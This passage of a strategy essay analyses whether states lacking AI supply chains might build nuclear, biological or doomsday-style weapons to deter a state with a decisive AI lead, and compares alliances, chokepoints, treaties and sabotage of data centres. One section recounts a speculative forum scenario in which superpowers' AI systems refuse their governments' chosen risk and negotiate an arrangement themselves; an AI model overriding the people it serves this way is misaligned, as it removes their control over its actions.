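The timing of nuclear proliferation fits poorly with the claim that military superiority pushes other states to arm. Only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since 1989, and Pakistan probably had them before the Cold War ended. Debs and Monteiro argue that American dominance slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because allies trusted American protection and adversaries feared an attack. A state leading in AI might have the same effect if it protected its allies and could credibly threaten its adversaries, though this would not reassure the adversaries.

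Several selection effects make these comparisons less reliable. A government that expects an attack may never start a programme, so the 12% of programmes that other states bombed understates the danger for a typical weak state with powerful enemies. The same figure may overstate the danger for a state with no serious quarrels, because Iraq, Syria and Iran were already in bitter conflicts. Historians also know how each case ended, and Sagan complains that scholars often start from a decision to build a weapon and look back for the threat that "must" have caused it. If they always do this, security will seem to explain almost every case.

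Memorable cases can mislead governments too. North Korean officials have cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons, and Ukraine's seems to support the same conclusion. But Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan, Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up nuclear weapons or programmes, and no enemy has invaded any of them. Libya had no finished weapon to give up, and NATO intervened because of an uprising. Even so, leaders who fear an attack are likely to remember Libya and Ukraine better than the seven states that were not invaded.

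### How an AI advantage would differ

Earlier military superiority usually grew slowly enough for some states to respond. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly, and the American arsenal was small for most of that time. Pakistan took well over a decade to build a nuclear weapon. If AI progress became very fast, a state that waited for clear evidence of a decisive lead would probably start too late. To respond in time, a state would have to arm based on a forecast, and few governments have taken that risk.

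Hiroshima also showed every government what the atomic bomb could do, whereas a state leading in AI could keep its best systems secret. Other governments might overlook a real advantage or fear one that did not exist. The leading state would probably find a nuclear programme like Iran's more easily than inspectors and satellites do now.

An advantage from AI may differ from earlier ones most in how long it lasts. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or invent something better. The Soviet Union did both. A state without an AI supply chain may be unable to do either, and must then depend on another power catching up with the leader. If it believes that nobody will, it cannot count on the danger passing, so it has a stronger motive to arm than most governments of the nuclear age had.

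## Would such weapons deter a state with a decisive advantage?

An asymmetric weapon might deter a far stronger state from conquering the state that holds it, because even a small chance of retaliation can outweigh the value of conquest. It would be much less effective against gradual pressure. It would also be dangerous to keep, since several ways of making the threat harder to defeat also make an accident more likely.

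### What deterrence requires

For the weapon to deter, enough of it must survive an attack and get through the leader's defences. The leader must know that the weapon exists and believe that its owner would use it. The leader must also expect the owner not to use the weapon if the leader leaves it alone, because otherwise the leader would gain nothing from restraint.

Suppose that subduing the weaker state is worth *G* to the leader, and that successful retaliation would cost the leader *L*. If *t* is the chance that retaliation succeeds, the attack is worth *G* − *tL*, so it pays only if

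*t* < *G*/*L*.

If *L* is twenty times *G*, the threshold is 5%. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation also loses the prize, which makes the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 4.8%.

A weapon can therefore be quite unreliable and still deter. If it has a 50% chance of surviving, its owner has a 40% chance of using it, and it has a 50% chance of getting through, *t* is 10%, which is twice the threshold. But a leading state with much better AI could lower all three probabilities. Halving each would cut *t* to 1.25%, making an attack worthwhile even if the leading state could not reliably stop the weapon at any single stage.

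### Why *G* and *L* are so hard to know

The gain *G* from subduing a poor country might be small, especially for a state whose AI and robots already supply most of what it needs. But a leader that wanted a permanent world order might see even one armed holdout as an obstacle. Acquiring the weapon could then raise *G* enough to make its owner worth subduing.

*L* depends on how much the leading state values what it could lose and on how well it could recover. A state with superintelligence might expect to treat a new disease or repair its networks quickly, but it would find out whether it was right only after the attack.

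The threshold would be 10% if the leader thought *L* was ten times *G*, and 0.5% if it thought *L* was 200 times *G*. A weapon with a 2% chance of successful retaliation would deter the leader only in the second case, and the weapon's owner would have to guess which ratio the leader believed. Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy at RAND, concluded in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that logic alone cannot settle such contests, because each side's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

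### Hiding from a better observer

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) thought that nuclear weapons could easily be made to survive an attack because they are small, light and easy to move. A minor power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let other governments infer that it had more. To be deterred, its enemy would only have to believe that some might survive. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying all of them.

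In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of a later book with Waltz, Sagan replies that armed forces give away their secrets through habit. American analysts found the missiles in Cuba partly because Soviet crews arranged their air defences in the same star pattern as at home. The analysts located missile silos inside the Soviet Union by looking for triple fences and unusually wide bends in the access roads. North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste in buildings that copied a Soviet design American intelligence already knew.

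Submarines had the same problem. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy left many messages on an undersea cable unencrypted, and a sign on the beach told fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. The US Navy tapped it, learned when and where missile submarines would patrol in the Pacific, and had an attack submarine follow each one. The Soviet Union kept using the cable until a spy revealed the operation.

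AI could find regularities like these in large collections of images and signals. A weaker state might follow Waltz's advice carefully and never learn that the leader had identified all ten real weapons. Biological and cyber programmes leave fewer visible traces, but they still depend on people who talk, travel and use computers.

Building a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike also takes time. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but, according to Sagan, had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence in the 1960s would require sustained effort and hard choices. If the leading state's AI kept improving, a state trying to deter it would have to keep up that effort for as long as it wanted protection.

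### The problem of announcing it

A secret weapon cannot deter anyone. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, as Ellsberg recounts, the Soviet Union installs a machine that will destroy all human life if anyone attacks the country, but an American bomber sets it off before the Soviet leader has told the world about it. Governments usually take more care to make their weapons known. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan describes the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 as loud announcements that both could retaliate.

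A state that announces such a weapon too early invites an attack before it can retaliate. Waltz thought such attacks would rarely succeed for long, because the victim could start again unless the attacker kept striking or occupied the country, and either would be difficult and costly. He argued that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq only made Arab states more determined. But his argument depends on repeated attacks being hard to sustain. A leading state that could find a rebuilt plant within days and destroy it at little risk might be willing to do so indefinitely.

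A state may also find it hard to prove that its weapon works. Schelling points out that it may have to reveal technical details, which can help the other side prepare a defence. It could demonstrate a missile by testing it over the sea, but it could not safely demonstrate a contagious weapon, so the leading state would have to judge the claim from indirect evidence.

A state could instead leave its rivals unsure whether it has such a weapon. Waltz observed that Egypt could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads. If the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the weapon exists, and a 30% chance that retaliation would succeed if it does, *t* is 6%, just enough to deter when *L* is twenty times *G*. Better surveillance would make this ambiguity harder to maintain. Even a fall in the first estimate from 20% to 15% would reduce *t* to 4.5% and make an attack worthwhile.

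### Would the leader believe it?

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also ruin the state that made it. Ellsberg lists four ways a state can make such a threat more believable: bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make its opponent unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A weak state could try any of them, but a leading state with excellent intelligence might be able to tell if it was pretending.

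As with North Korea, the threat is most believable when the state's survival is at stake. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons are poorly suited to blackmail, since a government could hardly expect to carry out the threat without endangering itself.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) also argue, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine because the stakes were not high enough for the United States to risk a Russian nuclear strike. They expect a state with a large AI lead to win such wars more easily even if every nuclear arsenal remains secure.

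An asymmetric weapon gives a weaker state little protection against a leading state that demands one concession at a time, because no single demand would justify retaliation that led to the weaker state's own destruction.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling describes a kind of threat that does not require anyone to choose suicide. A state enters a situation that neither side can fully control, where a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstood move might lead to disaster. The opponent then has to fear the situation itself. Getting through one crisis does not discredit the threat, because the next one could still end in disaster.

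A threat of this kind can also be better for the state that makes it. Let *P* be the chance that the threat fails for some unrelated reason, perhaps because the leader never understood it. Let π be the chance that the state then carries it out. Count being left alone as worth 1 more than being subdued, and mutual disaster as worth *Y* less than being subdued. Schelling's condition for making the threat is

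1 − *P* − *P*π*Y* > 0.

Suppose *Y* is 20. If retaliation is certain, the state should make the threat only if it is more than 95% sure that the threat will work. If the chance of retaliation is 5%, the state needs to be only a little more than 50% sure. Under Schelling's assumptions, both threats would deter a leader whose *L* is twenty times *G*, so the smaller threat is better.

It is hard to create a risk of the right size. Schelling notes that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to actually loosen its control, for example by dispersing its weapons or letting local commanders decide when to use them. A state with poor safeguards might pose this kind of threat unintentionally.

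### Doomsday machines and dead hands

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, took the idea of commitment to its extreme in 1960. In a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a $10 billion device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

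According to a Hudson Institute account, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. His doomsday machine does well on the first four and badly on the last two. He thought it would provoke a rival more than almost anything short of an attack, and that the rival would rush to build its own. Each side would probably begin its rules by forbidding the other's machine. A failure would kill everyone, and no one could intervene to stop it.

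Kahn expected most leaders to surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, rather than own such a device. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built one or would build one. Apart from moral and political objections, Kahn's main reason was that both were fairly satisfied with the existing order. That reason is much weaker for a small state that expects to lose its independence forever.

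A "dead hand" system is less extreme, because it automates retaliation with existing weapons. Goldstein and Salib suggest that nuclear states might adopt such systems if they feared domination by a state with advanced AI. The weapons might launch unless someone sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weaker state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, relying on damage to the climate instead of missiles that the leading state might intercept. Goldstein and Salib call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous.

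An automatic launch system reduces doubts about whether anyone would retaliate after losing the war, and it makes killing the government less useful. But it also gives the attacker new targets. A leading state with superior cyber capabilities might forge the signal that holds back the launch while it destroys the weapons.

Ordinary faults could also cause a launch. Suppose that the owner must send a signal every day, that each signal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and that any failure causes a launch. The chance of an accidental launch over fifty years is then about 1.8%. If the failure rate is one in 100,000, the chance is about 17%. The designers could allow several missed signals before launch, but this would give an attacker more time.

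### A threat against the biosphere

In a speculative scenario posted on an online forum in 2026, the United States and China prepare an agreement on superintelligence that would lock in their dominance. Several smaller countries threaten to destroy the biosphere if the agreement goes ahead or if anyone interferes with their weapons. There is no evidence that any government has such a plan.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the superpowers treat the threat as a bluff and overthrow the governments over about a year, but a weapon released earlier begins to consume remote forests. In the other, the superpowers have a 90–95% chance of defeating the threat, but their AI systems refuse to accept a 5–10% risk of extinction and negotiate an arrangement that includes the smaller countries. The author asks whether any of this is unreasonable.

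Carrying out the threat would be irrational for almost any government, because its people could survive foreign domination but not extinction. Making the threat could still be rational if the government were almost certain it would work. If extinction were 100 times as bad as subordination, and the government were certain to release the weapon if the threat failed, Schelling's condition would require more than 99% confidence that the threat would succeed. No government could reasonably be that confident in its first dealings with superintelligence.

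However, the threat could deter the superpowers even if they doubted it. They would lose so much more from extinction than they could gain from locking in their dominance that a 1% chance of it should be enough to stop them. They would probably regard a promise to destroy the world as a bluff, but they could still reasonably fear that a small, frightened state would lose control of the weapon.

A bigger weakness of the scenario is that its trigger is hard to recognise, because domination, unlike an invasion, can become permanent through a series of small steps. A state that set its trigger early might end the world over a misunderstanding, while one that waited for certainty might lose the ability to act. The hopeful ending also overlooks that if a few countries won a place in the agreement by threatening the biosphere, every excluded country would have a reason to copy them.

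### How accident risks add up

Suppose that ten states had such weapons, and that each had a 0.1% chance per year of an accidental or unauthorised release. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one release over fifty years would be

1 − 0.999^500,

or about 39%. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Yearly risk per state | 1 state | 10 states | 20 states |
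|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The table's inputs are illustrative, since these weapons do not exist and their accident risk has not been measured. The table also treats the risks as independent, which they might not be. If every state raised its alert level in the same crisis, accidents would tend to cluster. The chance of at least one accident would then be lower than the table suggests, but several at once would be more likely.

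Nuclear states have together held their weapons for roughly 500 state-years without a known accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. If the risk had been 0.6% per state per year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no such explosion in that time. The record is therefore evidence against risks much above 0.6%, but it is compatible with a risk of 0.1%.

For one state, a 0.1% yearly risk of an accident comes to about 4.9% over fifty years. In the earlier example, the weapon reduced the state's chance of losing its sovereignty by three percentage points. If an accident would be at least as bad for the state as conquest, the weapon would do it more harm than good.

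Accident risk also weakens deterrence by making restraint less rewarding. If the leader leaves the weapon alone, it accepts a chance *e* that an accident will cause the same loss *L*. If an attack would remove that danger, the attack pays when

*t* < *G*/*L* + *e*.

With *G*/*L* at 5% and *e* at 4.9%, the threshold nearly doubles, to 9.9%. A weapon with a 7% chance of successful retaliation would deter the leader if it were safe, but not if it were this prone to accidents. If a state deliberately loosened its control to make its threat more believable, this would strengthen deterrence only if it raised *t* by more than it raised *e*.

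### Caution or carelessness

Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make their owners careful. Leaders do not need to calculate precisely if the possible loss is enormous, and weak states have the most to fear from a mistake. He argued that even rulers outsiders considered irrational had become cautious when their power was at risk. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, stopped provoking Britain once it seemed British troops might come. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* reports that Waltz later expected even Iraq to behave more cautiously with nuclear weapons than without them.

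Sagan doubts that a government's interest in safety is enough to produce it, because large organisations follow routines, protect their reputations and hide mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a Californian base, then launched the tenth in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. At another base, officers rigged missiles so they could launch them on their own, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

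These incidents happened in a country with strong civilian control of its armed forces, and Sagan expects worse where that control is weak. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they make a system more complicated and can hide faults. Sagan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, which is how a dead hand system would be designed to work.

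AI could make nuclear crises harder to control. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues that AI trained on one country's ideas about deterrence might misread another's signals. Russian doctrine, for example, treats deterrence as continuous military and non-military pressure, in peace as well as war. A move meant as a warning might therefore look like preparation for an attack. Some researchers think faster and more accurate analysis could reduce such mistakes, but Zatsepina replies that this would require transparency and trust that rivals rarely have. Her analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how often AI would cause such errors.

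Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Waltz's debate with Sagan an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. How unfair it is depends on the weapon. Waltz wrote that the world would not end if weak states used their nuclear weapons. That is probably true of a few small arsenals, but it would not be true of a weapon that could spread around the planet. He also considered it fortunate that nuclear weapons were spreading slowly. If fear of superintelligence led many states to arm within a few years, they would have little time to learn to handle their weapons safely.

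Waltz's case is therefore strongest for a small nuclear force under firm control. Most states without an AI supply chain would find this the hardest deterrent to build before the leading state could stop them.

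## What else could these states do?

Most states without an AI supply chain have safer options than an asymmetric weapon. Most of these options are less likely to provoke an attack, though none would reliably protect a state from a leader that already held a decisive strategic advantage. The main exception among these states is one that is isolated and in open conflict with the leader, because nearly every alternative to a weapon needs a willing partner.

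### Siding with a superpower

A weaker state can ally itself with the superpower it expects to win and hope for good treatment afterwards. Analysts who modelled the geopolitics of rapid AI development in 2025 call this the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rival. It then has to respect its ally's sovereignty, which the ally could not force it to do. The analysts find the prospect bleak, because the ally would lose its autonomy even if its superpower won.

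Two of those dangers are not reasons to stay neutral, however. A war between superpowers or an AI that escaped human control would probably harm neutral states too. Choosing a side mainly changes how the winner treats the state. Let *w* be the chance that the patron wins, *a* the chance that it then respects its ally, and *e* the chance that the other superpower, if it wins, respects a state that backed its rival. Let *n* be the chance that either winner respects a neutral state. Alliance is the better bet if

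*wa* + (1 − *w*)*e* > *n*.

If *a* is 80%, *e* is 20% and *n* is 50%, the state should choose a side only if its patron has a more than 50% chance of winning. If *a* is only 60%, that chance has to exceed 75%, so the choice depends on the patron's goodwill as much as on its technology.

Some allies can also raise the patron's chance of winning, which gives them bargaining power. Forethought considers it unclear whether the United States or China would develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial contest that followed. It advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States in return for continued access to leading AI and new military technology. They have to agree the terms before it is clear who will win, since the United States would need its allies much less afterwards. Forethought admits that the hard part is making sure the allies receive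 what they were promised.

States with less to offer can still provide sites and electricity for data centres, as the United Arab Emirates does. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with a superpower as one of four approaches it recommends to middle powers. But hosting a patron's data centres can make a state a target. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a third commercial site, in Bahrain, was hit, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026).

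An ally can also lose control over its own forces. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection and washed ashore in 2022 on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it there. During the Iran war, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region at the White House's request. Gupta argues that buying from several suppliers or building systems at home reduces this dependence but does not end it, because the chips and models still come from abroad.

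Patrons can also demand concessions in return for access. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the United States used its technological dominance to seek trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies. A patron may also harm an ally without considering it. In *The Moonshot*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026) argues that the American government did not seriously consider its allies when it ordered the cut-off of June 2026, which he describes as collateral damage from a domestic dispute. If he is right, goodwill alone does not protect an ally, which must also be important enough for its patron to take into account.

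### Making the leader need you

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are important because they hold chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Winter-Levy and his two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment think such positions are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that threaten middle powers most. A state with a chokepoint does not have to threaten anyone openly, because the leading state would lose a great deal by cutting it off.

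How much the leader would lose depends heavily on time. If its stocks last *S* years, a replacement takes *R* years, and each year of shortage costs it *ℓ*, the total loss is roughly

*ℓ*(*R* − *S*).

Suppose a supplier cut off the leader, which had six months of stocks and needed five years to replace the supplier. If the shortage cost the leader $300 billion a year once its stocks ran out, the total loss would be about $1.35 trillion. If better AI shortened the replacement time to two years, the loss would fall to $450 billion. Factories would still take time to build, so a chokepoint in manufacturing should last longer than one in software.

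Controlling a chokepoint won't help, though, if the leader gains a decisive advantage before its stocks run out. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, those already in factories would keep printing chips, so an embargo might take years to reduce the chip supply. The Dutch could cut it sooner by refusing to maintain the installed machines. A South Korean embargo on memory would also work faster, since every new AI chip needs memory. Even under a complete embargo, the leader could keep running its existing data centres and use them to improve its software.

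Using the threat also shortens the time it remains effective. China's efforts to copy ASML's machines followed Western export controls, and the United States would presumably respond to a Dutch embargo in the same way, with more money and with control over some of the machines' components. In another essay, *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht writes that Dutch export controls might go against the economic interests of the Netherlands but could still appeal to middle powers as a "desperation move" to slow AI down. He adds that many countries acting together might also slow it through regulation that reduces AI companies' revenue. Either measure would be more likely to work against a leader that was still years from its goal.

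Few states could create a new chokepoint in time. Taiwan, which has one in semiconductors, began investing in the industry in the early 1980s. Chatham House recommends specialisation mainly to middle powers that already have industrial strengths, which is sensible advice for Japan but of little use to a state with hardly any industry.

States that control no chokepoint might gain some leverage by threatening to change suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that India, France and Japan combine Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese hardware. If the United States restricted their access, they could move to open models and chip designs from elsewhere, and an American government that wanted to keep their business might offer better terms. The threat works as long as the alternatives are nearly as good. Nobody would believe it if the leader's models became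 far better than anything else, which is when these countries would most need leverage.

The economist Cristina Caffarra doubts that some of these arrangements count as leverage. Leicht had suggested combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that this would lead to further capture by American companies. The disagreement is about who would lose more if the arrangement ended. European factories rebuilt around an American model could take years to switch to another, while the American company might lose one group of customers and keep much of what it had learned from them. Buyers of ASML's machines, by contrast, can't learn to make them just by using them.

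Leicht thinks economic ties are enough only while AI remains mainly a civilian technology. A government that restricts its best models for military reasons has decided to give up some trade. An ally could influence that decision only by supplying something the leading state's AI programme or armed forces could not do without.

### Making good use of cheaper AI

A state can also accept that others will build the leading models and concentrate on using whatever models it can get. Almost any government can do this, and it makes a state richer and better defended even if no superpower gains a decisive advantage. Whether it also protects the state's independence depends on how AI develops.

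Winter-Levy and his colleagues base their advice to middle powers on how fast the leading models improve and how far those models are ahead of open or other cheap models, a gap they call the "frontier premium". These two variables produce four scenarios. The table lists each scenario by name, with what it would mean for a state without a chokepoint in the last column.

| Progress | Gap | Scenario | A state without a chokepoint |
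|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Can use cheap models and has time to learn from others' mistakes |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Can get capable AI but must reorganise its economy and armed forces very quickly |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Depends on its supplier's terms but has time to negotiate them |
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Has little to offer for access and falls further behind each year |

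In Chokepoint World, AI companies find ways to stop others distilling their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect the American government to restrict access to the best systems in that case, though it might give allied governments some access. Adoption would therefore help other states least in the scenario where a decisive strategic advantage is most plausible.

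Fast progress and a large gap may also tend to occur together, because models that need enormous amounts of computing power could produce both. Suppose each has a 50% chance. Chokepoint World would then have a 25% chance if the two were independent, but a 40% chance if fast progress made a large gap 80% likely. A government that considered the two dangers separately would underestimate the chance of the worst case.

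For now the gap is small enough for adoption to work well. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that in mid-July 2026 one widely used index ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fourth among all models, and that Moonshot had promised to release it for download. New laptops can run models of about 120 billion parameters without connecting to a data centre, but Kimi K3 is more than twenty times that size. So a poor state can own useful AI but may still have to rent the computers that run the best open models.

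The strongest open models have come from Chinese companies since 2025, so a state that uses them to avoid depending on the United States may end up depending on China instead. President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in July and promised to help developing countries use it. Twenty-nine countries had just founded an AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep supporting open models, but it could stop doing so.

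Some economists' reasoning supports adoption more strongly. Companies that sell a technology with many uses often keep only a small share of the value it creates, and competition between AI companies could hold prices down. Most of the factories, hospitals and workers that would use AI are outside the United States, so other countries should get much of the gain. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to transform and do not need to win the race. Neither argument supports adoption much if the leader stops selling access or can replace foreign workers and factories with robots.

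Leicht accepts this limit. In the worst case, he argues, only a state with its own leading model would be sovereign. He estimates that such a model would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or roughly 0.6% a year of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. ECFR also wants middle powers to pool their resources and to try approaches that might cost less. It notes that in 2024 the United States and China released 73 leading models, while the rest of the world released 13.

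Time and agreement are bigger obstacles to a joint AI project than money. Airbus, which European countries created by merging competing aircraft makers, is an encouraging precedent, but it did not have to catch up with a rival that might be doubling its capability every few months. A group that started far behind could also finish only if the leader let it.

### Stopping anyone from building superintelligence

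If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, middle powers could try to prevent it altogether. The analysts who described the Vassal's Wager have proposed a binding agreement for this purpose. Its members would not wait for the United States or China to join. They would start with trade, and increase the pressure on any state that went on with dangerous AI research:

1. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of their AI services.
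2. If a state crosses an agreed limit on research, members tighten the export controls and impose targeted sanctions.
3. If it continues, they move to a broad embargo and then to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, they treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

All members would take each step together, so that a superpower could not single out one of them for punishment. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India would roughly meet both conditions by themselves. But they would have much more influence if Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined, because the first step is mostly a threat to withhold chips, memory and machines.

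The proposal is meant to create more pressure as membership grows, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and whichever stayed out would face isolation. This could work if the superpowers were already nervous about superintelligence. But the proposal acknowledges that a superpower might accept any temporary loss if it thought it was a year from permanent dominance.

Keeping the members together would be difficult from the start. In an invented example, ten members each raise the chance of preventing superintelligence by two percentage points, and each would lose the equivalent of ten years' output if it were built. Their combined 20 points are worth two years' output to each member. Sanctions and retaliation cost each member only a quarter of a year's output, so the agreement is worthwhile. But a member that leaves saves that quarter of a year and gives up only its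 own two points, worth a fifth of a year. Each member would do better by leaving while the others stayed.

One proposal is to impose heavy penalties on members that defect. In this example, a penalty worth more than 5% of a year's output would remove the temptation. But the United States could offer a defecting member trade or military protection worth more than the penalty. It could also threaten members one at a time, and many of them rely on it for their defence.

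A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, avoids part of this problem by starting with the superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep current, safe uses of AI available. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states could also impose sanctions on a violator and, if other methods failed, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against its facilities. MIRI argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud computing can detect and stop restricted work elsewhere.

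That argument is convincing for a coalition that includes both superpowers. A coalition of middle powers would control some of the factories but only a small share of the computing power, and its military threat would be much weaker. The last step of its plan would be to attack a superpower's data centres. To make that threat believable, the coalition would need the backing of British or French nuclear forces, or asymmetric weapons of its own. Joint prevention is therefore an alternative to such weapons only if the economic steps are enough.

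### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to act without waiting for a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the rivals would attack AI projects instead of cities. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or threaten other targets.

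Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it. If every state knows this, none should start a race that others can stop it from finishing, and governments might hold off on building superintelligence until they have agreed on how to do it.

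States would have to work to keep a standoff of this kind stable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs ordinary services. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections without revealing commercial or military secrets.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single, unmistakable event, an AI project can grow in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, calls these salami-slicing tactics. He notes that China could also fail to see the danger, because many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough might also leave rivals no time to respond.

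Delaney also gives replies to these objections. Ambiguity can deter, as it does when Russia cannot know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft. A rival that starts with cyberattacks also reveals its limits gradually, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

He then estimates how likely the theory is to work. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance is about 25%. For a state with neither AI nor nuclear weapons, the last two figures should be far lower. If it had a 10% chance of causing a six-month delay and the United States had a 20% chance of backing down, the combined chance would be 1.4%.

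A delay also has to last. Suppose each round of sabotage delays the leader by six months and carries a 5% risk of a major war. Ten years of delay would take 20 rounds, with a 64% chance of at least one major war. Sabotage makes more sense as a way to force a negotiation than as a permanent policy, but a weak state can rarely force a superpower to negotiate.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines the danger of war more broadly. It considers three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, might lead to a preventive attack. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The version published by RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

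In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarises an argument that leaders deciding whether to attack would weigh four things: how power was about to shift, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they thought conflict was inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage, and less likely if they expect AI to spread slowly.

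Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. States outside the supply chain would therefore not be obvious targets while they had no AGI project, but a group of middle powers that pooled their money to build a leading model might become a target.

Strategists have considered attacks of both kinds. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a September report in which the American think tank CNAS raised the possibility of bombing Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. The suggestion concerned a surprise Chinese breakthrough and is not American policy, but it shows that the idea has moved from theory into mainstream strategic debate. Iran's strikes in March are weaker evidence, because Iran attacked nearby commercial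 sites during a war already under way. They show only that a state without leading AI can strike the leader's data centres in its own region.

The leader can also make such attacks less useful. Clark quotes a recommendation from the RAND study to spread AI development across many protected sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. This would ease the superpowers' rivalry if it worked, but it would also deprive states that had relied on sabotage of one of their few ways to slow the leader down.

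### How the options compare with weapons

Even an imperfect alternative can make a weapon a bad purchase. In the invented example from earlier, a weapon with a total cost of $62 billion was worth $120 billion to a state that faced a 30% chance of attack or coercion by a dominant leader. If an alliance or a useful export cut that chance to 10%, the weapon would be worth only $40 billion, less than its cost, so the state should not arm even though either one might still fail.

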